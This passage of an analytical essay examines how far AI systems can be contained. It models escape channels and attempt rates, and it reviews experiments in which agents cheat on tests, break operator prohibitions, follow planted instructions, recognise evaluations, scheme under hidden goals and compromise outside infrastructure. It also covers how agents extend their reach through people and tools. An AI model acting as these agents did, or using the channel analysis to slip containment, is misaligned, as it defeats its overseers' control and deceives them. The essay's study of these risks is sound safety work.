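Patching an environment lowers *m*, while improving the model raises *q*. Suppose the company's coding agent starts with a hundred unlisted channels and a 1% chance of finding each. If engineers close ninety of them, the probability that the agent finds at least one falls from 63% to 10%. If the company then switches to a model with a 10% chance of finding each remaining channel, the probability rises to 65%, slightly higher than at the start.

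To keep the probability at a tolerated level *p*, the engineers have to reduce *m* to ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*). If the company tolerates 10%, it can leave about ten channels open when *q* is 1%, but only one when *q* is 10%. If *q* is higher than the tolerated risk, the engineers have to close every channel.

The strong and opposing claims correspond to the two extremes of this formula. If *m* is zero, the probability is zero however capable the system is. If *m* is at least one and *q* approaches one, the probability approaches one and the differences between environments disappear. Between these extremes, the environment matters a great deal, as reading down the columns shows.

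The formula leaves out several factors, most of which lower the risk. A system may find a channel without using it to do harm. Channels also differ in how easy they are to find, and engineers tend to close the easy ones first, which lowers the risk by more than the number of patches suggests. If the system needs the same rare insight to find all ten channels, it finds either all or none, and the probability that it finds at least one is *q*, or 10% instead of 65%. A longer deployment, however, raises the risk by raising *q*.

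Most importantly, getting through one channel may only bring the system to another barrier. If a serious harm lies behind three barriers and the system has a 65% chance of getting past each, it has a 27% chance of getting past all three. If the chance for each is 10%, the overall chance is one in a thousand. The saying that a defender must succeed everywhere and an attacker only once is therefore true of parallel channels, but when barriers stand in a row, the attacker must get past all of them and the defender needs only one to hold. The calculation again assumes that the barriers fail independently. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, one character proposes to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it. The other replies that the computer must then store the key somewhere, and a thief can take that too. The better solution is to check passwords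 without storing them. A second barrier adds little if it relies on the same assumption as the first, whereas a design that no longer needs the assumption removes a whole class of channels.

Patches can also fail because, when designers forbid a system's preferred option, its next choice may be the most similar option that the ban doesn't cover. This problem is called *nearest unblocked strategy*. Lehman and colleagues give several examples. When Peter Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump, some grew into tall towers, because the score measured the height of the creature's centre of gravity. Krcah changed the score to measure how far the creature's lowest part rose from the ground, and got tall creatures that tipped over and swung their feet into the air. When William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point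 in space. The physicists corrected their model, but the search's next solutions violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

But in most of these cases patching worked. The makers of GenProg changed the scoring or banned certain behaviours and eventually got properly repaired programs. Other researchers fixed their simulators, and their creatures went on to evolve realistic ways of moving. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explores whether designers could make patches more general, so that a ban on one behaviour also covers similar ones. However, the researchers in these stories had the advantage that they could see when a result was absurd and start again.

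### Testing with weaker systems

The fourth premise is that designers of powerful AI won't have enough chances to start again. Yudkowsky makes a related case in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), whose central idea is that humanity gets only one "critical try" at artificial superintelligence (ASI). One commenter defines a critical try as an attempt that is likely to prevent any further attempts.

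The discussion under the post collects earlier replies from other AI safety researchers. Paul Christiano expects people to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks suggests that systems may behave deceptively before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods. Joe Carlsmith adds that people might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from that. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied any of this, and that the question is whether people will learn *enough*. Several participants agree that the disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones.

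They are discussing alignment, but the question for channels is similar. Suppose an environment has a hundred unlisted channels. Before deployment, the company tests it with a weak system that has a 1% chance of finding each channel per run, and engineers close every channel it finds. After a hundred test runs, about 37 channels remain on average. A stronger system with a 10% chance of finding each remaining channel then has about a 98% chance of finding at least one. After five hundred test runs, fewer than one channel remains on average, and the stronger system's chance of finding one falls to about 6%.

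Testing with weaker systems can work very well, provided that they have some chance of finding every channel. If the weak system would never find one of the channels, and the strong system finds it with probability 10%, the risk stays at 10% or more no matter how many tests the company runs. The fourth premise depends on channels of this kind. The air conditioner example suggests that they exist when the gap is a thousand years of science. It is much less clear whether they exist between one model and its successor, and developers who increase capability in small steps have a better chance of finding each channel while it is still hard to use.

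A test can also fail because it differs from real use. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. The software measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. This worked for a while, but then copying rates began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to behave differently in the test, whose inputs never varied. Making the inputs more realistic helped but did not solve the problem. Ofria succeeded only when he tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed offending organisms in real time.

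A dangerous route may stay open even after people have found it. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, at least two people had calculated before 1986 how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode under the conditions in which it did. The commenter says the authorities thought a technical fix too expensive and relied on a rule in the manuals, although the control system didn't display the key value that operators needed to follow it.

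### What intelligence cannot supply

One objection is that even a very intelligent system can't do what physics rules out. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will manage it. Missing information sets a similar limit. Each bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the possibilities, so a system needs about 40 bits to identify a password chosen at random from a trillion possibilities. If nothing the system has observed is correlated with the password, it can only guess.

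The case should rest on the evolved radio rather than on the usual reply, which is that every generation has thought its physics nearly complete and that the tenth century was wrong. The radio involved no new physics. Layzell knew that computers emit radio waves and that metal tracks can pick them up, but he hadn't thought of either as part of the experiment. Designers usually know the laws of nature far better than they know the contents of their own building, so the contents can still surprise them even if the objection is right about the laws. Similarly, the system can't deduce the password, but somebody may have left it in a file that the system is allowed to read.

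The objection still seriously weakens the opposing claim, which needs *q* to approach one for some channel in every useful environment. If the only ways out of an environment require information that never enters it, *q* stays close to zero at any level of capability. *Strong uncontainability* itself leaves open whether, under the best conditions, anyone could be nearer 20% or 80% confident of having contained an AI in a sandbox without rich outputs.

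### Closing the channels, and who does the searching

Critics of this argument also point out that channels are finite, so patient engineers could close them all. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses safeguards that the research organisation RAND considers promising, including air gaps (physical separation from other networks), Faraday cages, limits on the amount of data that can leave, and cryptography. The post replies that human attackers have already defeated many such safeguards and that a superintelligence should be expected to do better. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise cite humanity's poor record in computer security. Their examples include a 2024 study that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks for connecting language models to other programs.

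This record shows that systems people believed secure often weren't, so a deployer should doubt any claim that *m* is zero for a setting as complicated as the coding agent's. It is weaker evidence about simple settings, because human attackers work from outside with their own money, accomplices and equipment, while a confined system begins with only its outputs. The summariser has no network connection, and an employee checks its two pages against their sources, so it is quite plausible that no unlisted channel leads to a very large harm. But those restrictions also keep it from doing most of what the coding agent does.

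Defenders can also use AI to look for channels. In the arithmetic above, the company tested with a weak system. If it could test with one that finds each channel with probability 10% per run, fifty runs would leave, on average, about half a channel out of a hundred undiscovered. The company would still have to repair the weaknesses it found. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on the blog *Schneier on Security*, warns that people can no longer count on having time to patch a vulnerability after it becomes known. It adds that the balance between attack and defence has long favoured attackers. A company that tests before it deploys has an advantage over the defenders in the essay, because it can hold the system back until the repairs are finished.

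A company that wants to confine a system needs a searcher about as good at finding channels as the system itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans assisted by AI to keep up with the most capable systems, and that expectation matters most here. An earlier model may miss channels that only its successor can find. If the company uses a copy of the new model instead, the search is as good as it can be, but the engineers will learn of a channel only if the copy reports it.

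## The same system in different environments

Researchers can test the two arguments by running one model in several environments and counting what it does in each. If the environment hardly mattered, the counts would be similar. In published experiments the counts often differ enormously, though in many cases the researchers had changed something other than the system's access.

### Attempts and effects

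An out-of-scope action takes effect only if the system tries it and the environment lets it through. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, writes this as

*e* = *a* × *b*.

The attempt rate, *a*, is the probability that a system tries an out-of-scope action at a given step. The boundary yield, *b*, is the probability that the environment lets such an attempt take effect. Their product, *e*, is the hazard of an out-of-scope effect, or its probability at that step if the run has not already ended.

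Suppose that the company's coding agent takes 10,000 steps and makes 20 out-of-scope attempts, and that the environment blocks 15 of them. Then *a* is 0.2%, *b* is 25% and *e* is 0.05%, or one effect in 2,000 steps. If the engineers tighten the permissions so that only one attempt in twenty gets through, *e* falls to 0.01%. Training the agent to make a fifth as many attempts would have reduced *e* by the same amount. But the company can calculate *a* and *b* only if it logs blocked attempts. From the five effects alone, it couldn't tell whether the agent makes many attempts behind a strong boundary or few behind a weak one. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agents and found that only 23 even partially separated blocked attempts from successful ones.

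What a system tries depends on the tools it has, the feedback it gets and whether the environment has already blocked it, so Bouke warns against reading *a* as a property of the agent and *b* as a property of the environment. Suppose the agent responds to the tighter permissions by trying other routes, and its attempt rate rises from 0.2% to 1%. Then *e* is 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, the same as before the engineers tightened the permissions. If the agent instead stops and asks for help when something blocks it, the new permissions work better than the engineers calculated.

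The boundary yield, *b*, also depends on the system. If an environment blocks nine out of ten kinds of attempt, a system that chooses among them at random gets through 10% of the time, while one that recognises the open route gets through every time. The strong claim therefore holds only if *b* is zero for every sufficiently harmful action, however well the system chooses. According to the opposing claim, *b* approaches one as systems get better at choosing.

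A small experiment in *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (Ivanov, 2025) lets us estimate both quantities. Ivanov gave seven models a quiz about invented facts that nobody could pass honestly. The models were allowed to work in only one folder of a sandbox, forbidden to cheat, and told they were under surveillance. OpenAI's o4-mini tried to cheat in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. If we count whole runs instead of steps, *a* is 92%, *b* is 13% and *e* is 12%. Another OpenAI model, o3, tried in only 4 runs but succeeded in 2, so its *b* was 50% in the same environment. In the successful runs, the models altered off-limits quiz files but harmed nothing outside the test.

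Four attempts are far too few to show that o3 was better at cheating. The 13% figure also doesn't measure the sandbox's strength, because Ivanov had left known weaknesses in it and in some runs the model came close to success and then gave up. The attempt rates are more informative. Two Claude models never tried to cheat under the conditions in which o4-mini nearly always did, so different models can behave very differently in the same environment.

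### *The Missing Boundary*

The most careful experiment of this kind so far is *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. It tested five models on simulated work such as sorting a mailbox, preparing a software release or handling a customer's refund. Every task was legitimate, and the agent could always finish safely, even if that meant reporting a problem and waiting for instructions. The study counts any unauthorised action with an observable effect as "loss of control". That term usually means something much more serious, so "violation" is a better word for these results.

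Ying and colleagues varied three things: whether the agent was under pressure, for instance from a deadline; whether a forbidden action became available as a tool partway through the task; and whether the model could still see the operator's prohibitions. The third change imitates ordinary use, where the scaffolding of a long-running agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. In the experiment, the summary kept the goal and the progress so far but left out the prohibitions.

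The study has 1,800 runs. In the first 1,200, each model did each of six tasks five times under each of the eight combinations of the three factors. The table shows the share of runs with a violation, averaged over high and low pressure. Each figure is based on 300 runs.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Prohibitions missing | 0% | 55% |

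Both zeros follow from the design, because the simulation offered no unauthorised action in those runs. In the other column the forbidden tool always worked, so *b* is one and *e* equals *a*. The rise from 28 violations to 165 therefore comes entirely from a change in what the models tried to do. Pressure had a much smaller effect, raising the violation rate from 49% to 61% where the prohibitions were missing and the forbidden tool was available. One of the five models committed slightly fewer violations under pressure.

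Ying and colleagues next ran ten new tasks that combined pressure, missing prohibitions and a forbidden tool. Violations occurred in 62% of 250 runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 92%. When they repeated the 250 runs with the same tasks, pressure and tools but kept the prohibitions visible throughout, there were no violations.

This last comparison changes the system's information but not its access. The forbidden tool was available and would have worked in both sets of runs. In one task, the operator asked the agent to plan how to roll back a faulty service to an earlier version, but not to carry out the plan, and to wait for the person in charge if a preliminary check failed. The check failed. When the summary omitted the prohibition and included only the goal, the failed check and the fact that a direct rollback was possible, the model went ahead with the rollback.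 When the summary included the prohibition, the same model asked for approval.

Summarising did not itself cause the violations. On four of the ten tasks, Ying and colleagues also tested a summary that kept the prohibitions, and found no violations in 100 runs. On the same tasks, which were among those with the highest violation rates, summaries that omitted the prohibitions led to violations in 87% of runs.

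These results are stronger evidence of lost instructions than of disobedience. In most of the failures, the model no longer had any statement that the action was forbidden, and a human contractor with the same summary might well have done the same. The 9.33% is better evidence of disobedience, because the prohibition was visible in those 28 runs. Restoring the prohibitions eliminated violations in the ten later tasks, but visible prohibitions had not been enough in the original six, so they don't guarantee good behaviour. Even for the later tasks, no violations in 250 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

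In the dispute about access, it matters why a rate is zero. If the forbidden tool doesn't exist and there is no other way to do the same thing, the rate is zero for any model. If the tool exists but the instructions forbid its use, the rate is zero only as long as the model follows them. Ying and colleagues' results strongly support the weak claim, because changing a few sentences in the environment changed the outcome so much. But the strong claim covers every level of capability and every propensity, so it can't rest on a zero that depends on the model following instructions.

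### From words to actions

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested whether a model that respects a rule in conversation also respects it when it can act. It used two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, which are far behind today's best. The models handled requests to move money in a simulated bank, under rules that capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade getting around the cap. Each model received the same requests in three conditions: able only to write text, given a transfer tool in a bank that carried out forbidden transfers, and given a transfer tool in a bank that blocked them.

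With the tool, Llama broke the rules in up to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was framed. Yu and colleagues compare this with 0% in the text-only condition, which is also guaranteed by design because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. A fairer comparison is with what the models wrote. Llama's text never broke the rules, so its behaviour changed when it got the tool. Mistral's text broke them in up to 18% of runs, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models.

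Yu and colleagues also report that in one category of requests, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of runs where the bank blocked them, and completed them in 41% of runs where the bank allowed them. Bouke treats these figures as *a* and *a* × *b* from the same runs, which would make *b* one half, but neither bank let half of the attempts through.

The paper may simply have pooled the two conditions. Each condition had 50 runs per category, but the paper gives 100 as the number of runs behind these two figures. If it did pool them, all 41 completed transfers came from the 50 runs in which the bank allowed them, a rate of 82%. Llama would then have attempted violations equally often in both conditions, with *b* at zero in one and at one in the other. The paper doesn't confirm this, but under any interpretation the two figures are a poor basis for estimating how much a real boundary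 lets through.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gives better evidence that models behave differently when acting than when talking. It tested six recent models on eleven tasks, giving them the same information in every setting. In each task, an ordinary instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. For example, someone asks for a knife to be moved off a chopping board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. The settings ranged from answering a chat question about what a robot should do to controlling a simulated robot arm step by step. The share of unsafe responses rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm. These figures include cases where the model first declined but gave in when a scripted operator insisted.

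In the knife task, the models chose the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes when they had to give a single answer, but in 69 of 120 when they acted step by step. In 73% of the study's unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted, so missing information can't explain most of them. This failure differs from the one in *The Missing Boundary*, where the models acted after losing the relevant sentence. The operator had also asked for the action, so it was not quite out of scope.

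All of the increase came from three open-weight models. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. Two OpenAI models and Claude Fable 5.2 showed no measurable increase, so giving a model an arm does not by itself make it less safe. Alt suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained these models more broadly to act as agents, though the experiment can't establish the cause. The experiment had only eleven tasks, and Alt treats the figures for individual models as hypotheses.

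### Changing the scaffolding

Several studies from 2026 keep the model and task the same and change only the scaffolding, which they call the harness. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary jobs in which a document or message contained a planted malicious instruction. The attack succeeded against the model GLM-5.2 in 55% of runs under one harness, 24% under a second and 13% under a third. The model completed over 90% of its jobs under all three, so doing less work does not explain the lower rates. However, these attacks came from outside, and the result may not apply to actions a system starts on its own.

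Other studies found smaller effects or none. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offered agents tempting shortcuts in machine learning tasks and found no significant change when two models switched harnesses. In *ActBench* (2026), which also used malicious instructions, changing the model shifted the attack success rate by 84 percentage points, more than changing the harness did. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measured how often agents ruin correct work after a false accusation. Grok-4.5's rate rose from 27% to 43% under a different harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed between 48% and 50% under every harness tested.

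*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested whether models followed a bank's rules of conduct, suggests a possible reason the effect varies. One model handled 94% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but only 82% when it had to search for the rules. For another model, the choice of harness made no detectable difference. A harness may therefore matter most to a model that would otherwise miss or forget something, as the summaries did in the Tencent experiment.

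A harness can also change behaviour by giving the system an acceptable alternative to cheating. Bouke discusses ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so a model can pass only by taking a shortcut. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one part of the benchmark, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a person. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but it did so by removing an affordance, whereas the flag leaves every shortcut available. Bouke notes that the published figures aren't enough to tell whether the flag made the model less inclined to cheat or just ended runs before it cheated.

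In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside the scope of that evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's propensity to do this "can drop over 100x" when it runs with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model) that OpenAI's customers get.

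OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the experiments preliminary and gives no counts. It says the propensity fell to less than one per cent of the baseline, which is different from occurring in less than one per cent of runs. The baseline was measured with the kind of short, generic prompt that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The report attributes the drop to the production setup of ChatGPT in one place and to that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. Since the harness and the prompt changed together, nobody outside the company can tell which caused the drop, although the Codex prompts do encourage the model to stay within bounds.

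The missing counts matter because demonstrating a hundredfold drop takes many runs. If the model had compromised infrastructure in half of the baseline runs, OpenAI would have needed about 600 runs in the production setup without any cases to be 95% confident of a hundredfold reduction. If the baseline rate were lower, it would have needed more. A tenfold drop would still be strong evidence for the weak claim, but not for a ceiling.

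### From staged tests to real use

In almost all these experiments, researchers stage the opportunity by presenting the system with a forbidden tool, a shortcut or a hazard, then watch what it does. The results may not carry over to real use.

One reason is that models can often recognise tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. When it wasn't asked, the model mentioned being under evaluation much less often in its reasoning. In tests of alignment, it did so in 1% to 27% of runs, depending on the type of test.

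Suspicion of a test doesn't always change behaviour in the same direction. In the robot experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that presenting harmful requests as hypothetical made 37 open-weight models refuse outright slightly less often. A deployer therefore can't correct a test result simply by adding a safety margin in one direction.

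More realistic test environments help, up to a point. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) placed opportunities for misconduct in coding tasks within Google's real research code. Gemini models rarely showed signs of recognising a test and did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to be more goal-directed. Realism may not be enough for the most dangerous settings. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that models probably don't yet do many of the high-stakes tasks that worry evaluators, so the task itself can reveal that it is a test.

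Even a close simulation of the real environment can mispredict how a model will behave. Williams and colleagues took past conversations with ChatGPT, had a new model write the next reply, and used those replies to predict the model's behaviour after release. The predictions were usually accurate to within a factor of about two to five. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was for a minor kind of deception, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the error came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

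It is harder to say whether staged results apply to stronger systems. Ivanov found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, but tested only seven. A bigger problem is that researchers can stage only the opportunities they have thought of. In the Tencent simulation, the forbidden action appeared on the agent's list of tools, so finding it took no skill, and when it was absent there was no other route to find. This fixes *b*, which is good for measuring *a*, but it means the zeros in the table can't show what a more capable system would do in a real network, where there may be routes nobody has listed.

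Forecasts from past conversations have a similar limit. Williams and colleagues warn that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They also caution against taking their results as evidence about sudden changes in a model's affordances. The company could use its summariser's records to predict how a new model would summarise, but those records would be of very little use for predicting what that model would do with cloud credentials.

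## How far a system can reach in digital and physical space

In most of the experiments above, the model could directly reach the thing at risk, such as a tool on its list or a file in a nearby folder. In ordinary use, a system's effects often pass through several machines and people before anyone notices them. If the company's coding agent changes a line of code, the change may cause a problem three weeks later on a customer's computer in another country. An operator has to trace such effects all the way to know how much harm is possible.

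### The environment as a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. To describe an environment, let the nodes be machines, accounts, people and devices, and draw an arrow from one node to another whenever the first can influence what the second does or contains. The reach of a system *s* is then every node that one can get to from *s* by following arrows:

*R*(*s*) = { *v* ≠ *s* : a path of arrows leads from *s* to *v* }.

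A system's direct reach is the set of nodes at the end of links its operator granted. The rest of *R*(*s*) is its indirect reach. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in AI agents, describes a similar measure that counts all the resources a user or program can access in a graph of permissions. That measure does not count influence that passes through a person who takes advice.

A system has indirect reach through the programs, people and other AI agents that use its output. The coding agent may write to a database that the billing program also reads. It may leave a document that someone uses a year later, so a system's reach can outlast its running time. A manager may follow its recommendation, or another AI agent may read its notes and act on them with its own permissions.

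Suppose that the coding agent's environment has six nodes: the agent, the project files, an engineer, a build server that turns the files into a finished program, an update server that distributes the program, and a customer's computer. The links are:

- agent → project files
- agent → engineer
- engineer → project files
- project files → build server
- build server → update server
- update server → customer's computer

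The agent's direct reach is the files and the engineer. The other three nodes are within its indirect reach.

| Link removed | What the agent can still reach | Number of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Files, engineer, build server, update server, customer's computer | 5 |
| Agent → project files | The same | 5 |
| Project files → build server | Files, engineer | 2 |

Taking away the agent's access to the files leaves its reach unchanged, because it can still suggest a change to the engineer, who types it in. Cutting the link from the files to the build server removes more than half of its reach. The company could do this by having the agent work on a prototype that nobody ships. The link to the build server isn't one of the agent's permissions, so a review of those permissions would not have revealed it.

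Real software often gives an AI system several routes to the same data. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a purpose-built tool, through a web browser with the user's login details, or by running code with an access token. Disconnecting only the purpose-built tool may therefore leave the system's access unchanged.

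A node is either within reach or not, so risk can change a lot while reach stays the same. Suppose on a given day a serious mistake by the agent has a 20% chance of entering the files directly and a 2% chance of entering them through the engineer. If a mistake in the files then has a 50% chance of getting as far as the customer, the customer's risk is ½ × (1 − 0.8 × 0.98), or about 11%. Without the agent's direct access it is 1%. The customer's computer is within reach either way, so the worst possible outcome is the same, but removing direct access makes it about ten times less likely.

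Reach also depends on what counts as an influence. If every conceivable effect counts, nearly everything can reach nearly everything else, which doesn't help an operator. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) links two AI agents only if they can exchange messages or one can write to something the other reads, and only if their permissions span enough of the organisation. The score for this span rises with the sensitivity of the resources and with their distance apart in the organisation's hierarchy. Security staff choose the minimum score, θ. A lower θ produces more links, so two companies with identical networks could report different reach for the same agent.

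Parisel counts the permissions of every agent that the first one can influence, but warns that this measures exposure and does not show that the first agent could command the others. The same caution applies to the six-node graph. If the engineer also runs the payroll, arrows lead from the agent to the engineer and from the engineer to the payroll, but the agent's code suggestions may not affect anyone's salary. A complete graph will therefore tend to overstate reach, though missing arrows may cause a graph to understate it. For example, nobody would have drawn an arrow for the metal tracks that the evolved radio used as an aerial.

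### Links gained during a run

A graph describes an environment at one moment. Suppose the company draws one on Monday and correctly lists five nodes within the agent's reach. On Wednesday the agent can't reproduce a fault, and the engineer lends it the password to a test database. Nobody remembers that the billing program reads from the same database. The agent has only asked for help, but Monday's list is now out of date because it leaves out the database and the billing program.

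Computer scientists have studied since the 1970s whether a program could ever obtain an access right that it lacks at the start. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no general procedure can answer this question for every possible set of rules, but it becomes answerable if designers restrict the rules. In the take-grant model, for example, a program can only take a right from something it has power over, pass on a right it already holds, or create something new and hold rights over it. Checking whether a given right could leak then takes time proportional to the size of the system. A company that builds its environment from rules this simple can work out in advance how far an agent's reach could grow. The calculation doesn't cover an engineer lending the agent a password unless the rules include what the engineer might do.

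*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves a related result for agents that delegate work to other agents. Each agent has a scope, which is a set of permitted resources, and a budget for potential damage. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and an agent may use a resource only if it is in scope and its score fits within the agent's remaining budget. If every agent passes on no more scope or budget than it has, no helper can use anything that the agent before it couldn't, however long the chain. This guarantee would be valuable for the company's group of agents, but it relies on the infrastructure to enforce the limits and on damage scores that were set at deployment and may since have become too low. It also doesn't limit what people and other programs do with a helper's output.

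New tools also add links between models and other software. Stein examined 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for making these links. The share of new tool packages written with detectable AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. This rise shows that building a new link now takes much less human work, but not that agents are extending their own reach, since people presumably asked for most of these tools.

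### Efficacy

A system that can reach a node may still have little control over it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) combines reach and control in the concept of efficacy, which is an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. Efficacy depends on how much control the agent has over outcomes in that environment and how much the environment matters to human life and well-being. For example, the paper compares a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out transactions worth millions of dollars.

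They distinguish three kinds of environment. In a simulated environment, the agent acts inside boundaries that its operators control, and they can often reset the environment. In a mediated one, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical one, the agent handles tangible objects itself, and its effects may be irreversible. The matrix below gives the efficacy levels, from 0 to 5.

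| Degree of control | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A system that can only observe scores zero in every column of the matrix. Among the other three rows, each step down or to the right adds one level, so a system with slight control over physical objects scores the same as one with complete control of a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a rough guide whose weights may need adjusting. They stress that the same model's position can vary greatly with its environment and tools.

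The matrix has no column that fits a live payment system, which is not a simulation, needs no human intermediary and contains no tangible objects. This gap is awkward for the dispute about access, because much of what the coding agent and the group of agents can affect is of this kind.

Empowerment, their suggested measure of control, also misses some indirect effects. It ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later observes. If the summariser's two pages lead a board to close a factory, the summariser never observes the closure, so its empowerment is close to zero even though its reach includes the factory.

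### Robots, laboratories and industrial equipment

AI systems already operate physical equipment, including in laboratories. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) reports from a laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks where robots have replaced the usual benches. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that ran an instrument for separating and identifying chemicals, in a search for the best oxidant for making a dye. The agent chose measurements, interpreted the results and flagged failed experiments. People had set the limits of the search, and any operation that changed the state of the equipment needed authorisation.

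Google has built a system in which agents design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot and use the results to revise their designs. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how the software keeps an up-to-date digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot's arm and the amount of liquid in each container. The software checks for collisions and mismatched containers before it sends a command. In one search the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still review the designs and supervise the robot.

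A laboratory robot has narrow physical reach. It can spoil samples and perhaps break an instrument, but its effects stay on the workbench unless someone carries the products elsewhere or acts on the results.

Industrial equipment differs mainly in how far its effects spread beyond the equipment itself. The controller of a water treatment plant may operate only a few dozen valves and pumps, but a whole town drinks the water. However, such equipment often has physical limits that no software can change. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens at a certain pressure whatever command the controller sends. Such limits are among the best examples for the strong claim, because even a more capable controller can't override them. But they limit only the harm their designers had in mind, so a relief valve doesn't prevent water contamination.

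### People as hands

A system without a robot can still do physical work by getting people to do it. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, has put AI agents in charge of a shop there and a café in Stockholm, where people still make and serve the coffee (Brooks, *The barista is human*, 2026). When the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). Each new employee extended the agent's physical reach beyond what it had at the start. An agent can also extend its reach by accident. The shop's agent, Luna, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of an error (OECD, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, 2026).

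Employees also filter out bad instructions. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) retells how the café's agent ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. The agent then proposed cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas caught the mistake because they could see the whole task and knew about eggs. Someone who does one small part of a larger plan has much less information to judge it by. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that people an agent hires for separate errands might not know that the errands add up to a crime.

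The website RentAHuman invites AI agents to hire people for physical errands, and advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks publicly listed there on one day in February 2026 for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. The median pay was $25 per worker. At least 99 of the tasks came through channels meant for software, although people may have posted some of those. The site's records labelled nearly all the posters as human, including everyone who used the software channels, so workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them.

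The market looks smaller when measured by completed work. Only 37 of the tasks were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling the job. Krook also points out that an agent needs a user's payment details or login before it can hire anyone. A deployer who withholds both prevents the agent from hiring people, unless it can find someone willing to work unpaid.

### A text channel to one person

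Suppose that a system has no tools and no money, and can only exchange text with one person, *p*. The graph then has a single arrow leaving the system, and its reach is *p* together with everything *p* can reach:

*R*(*s*) = {*p*} ∪ *R*(*p*).

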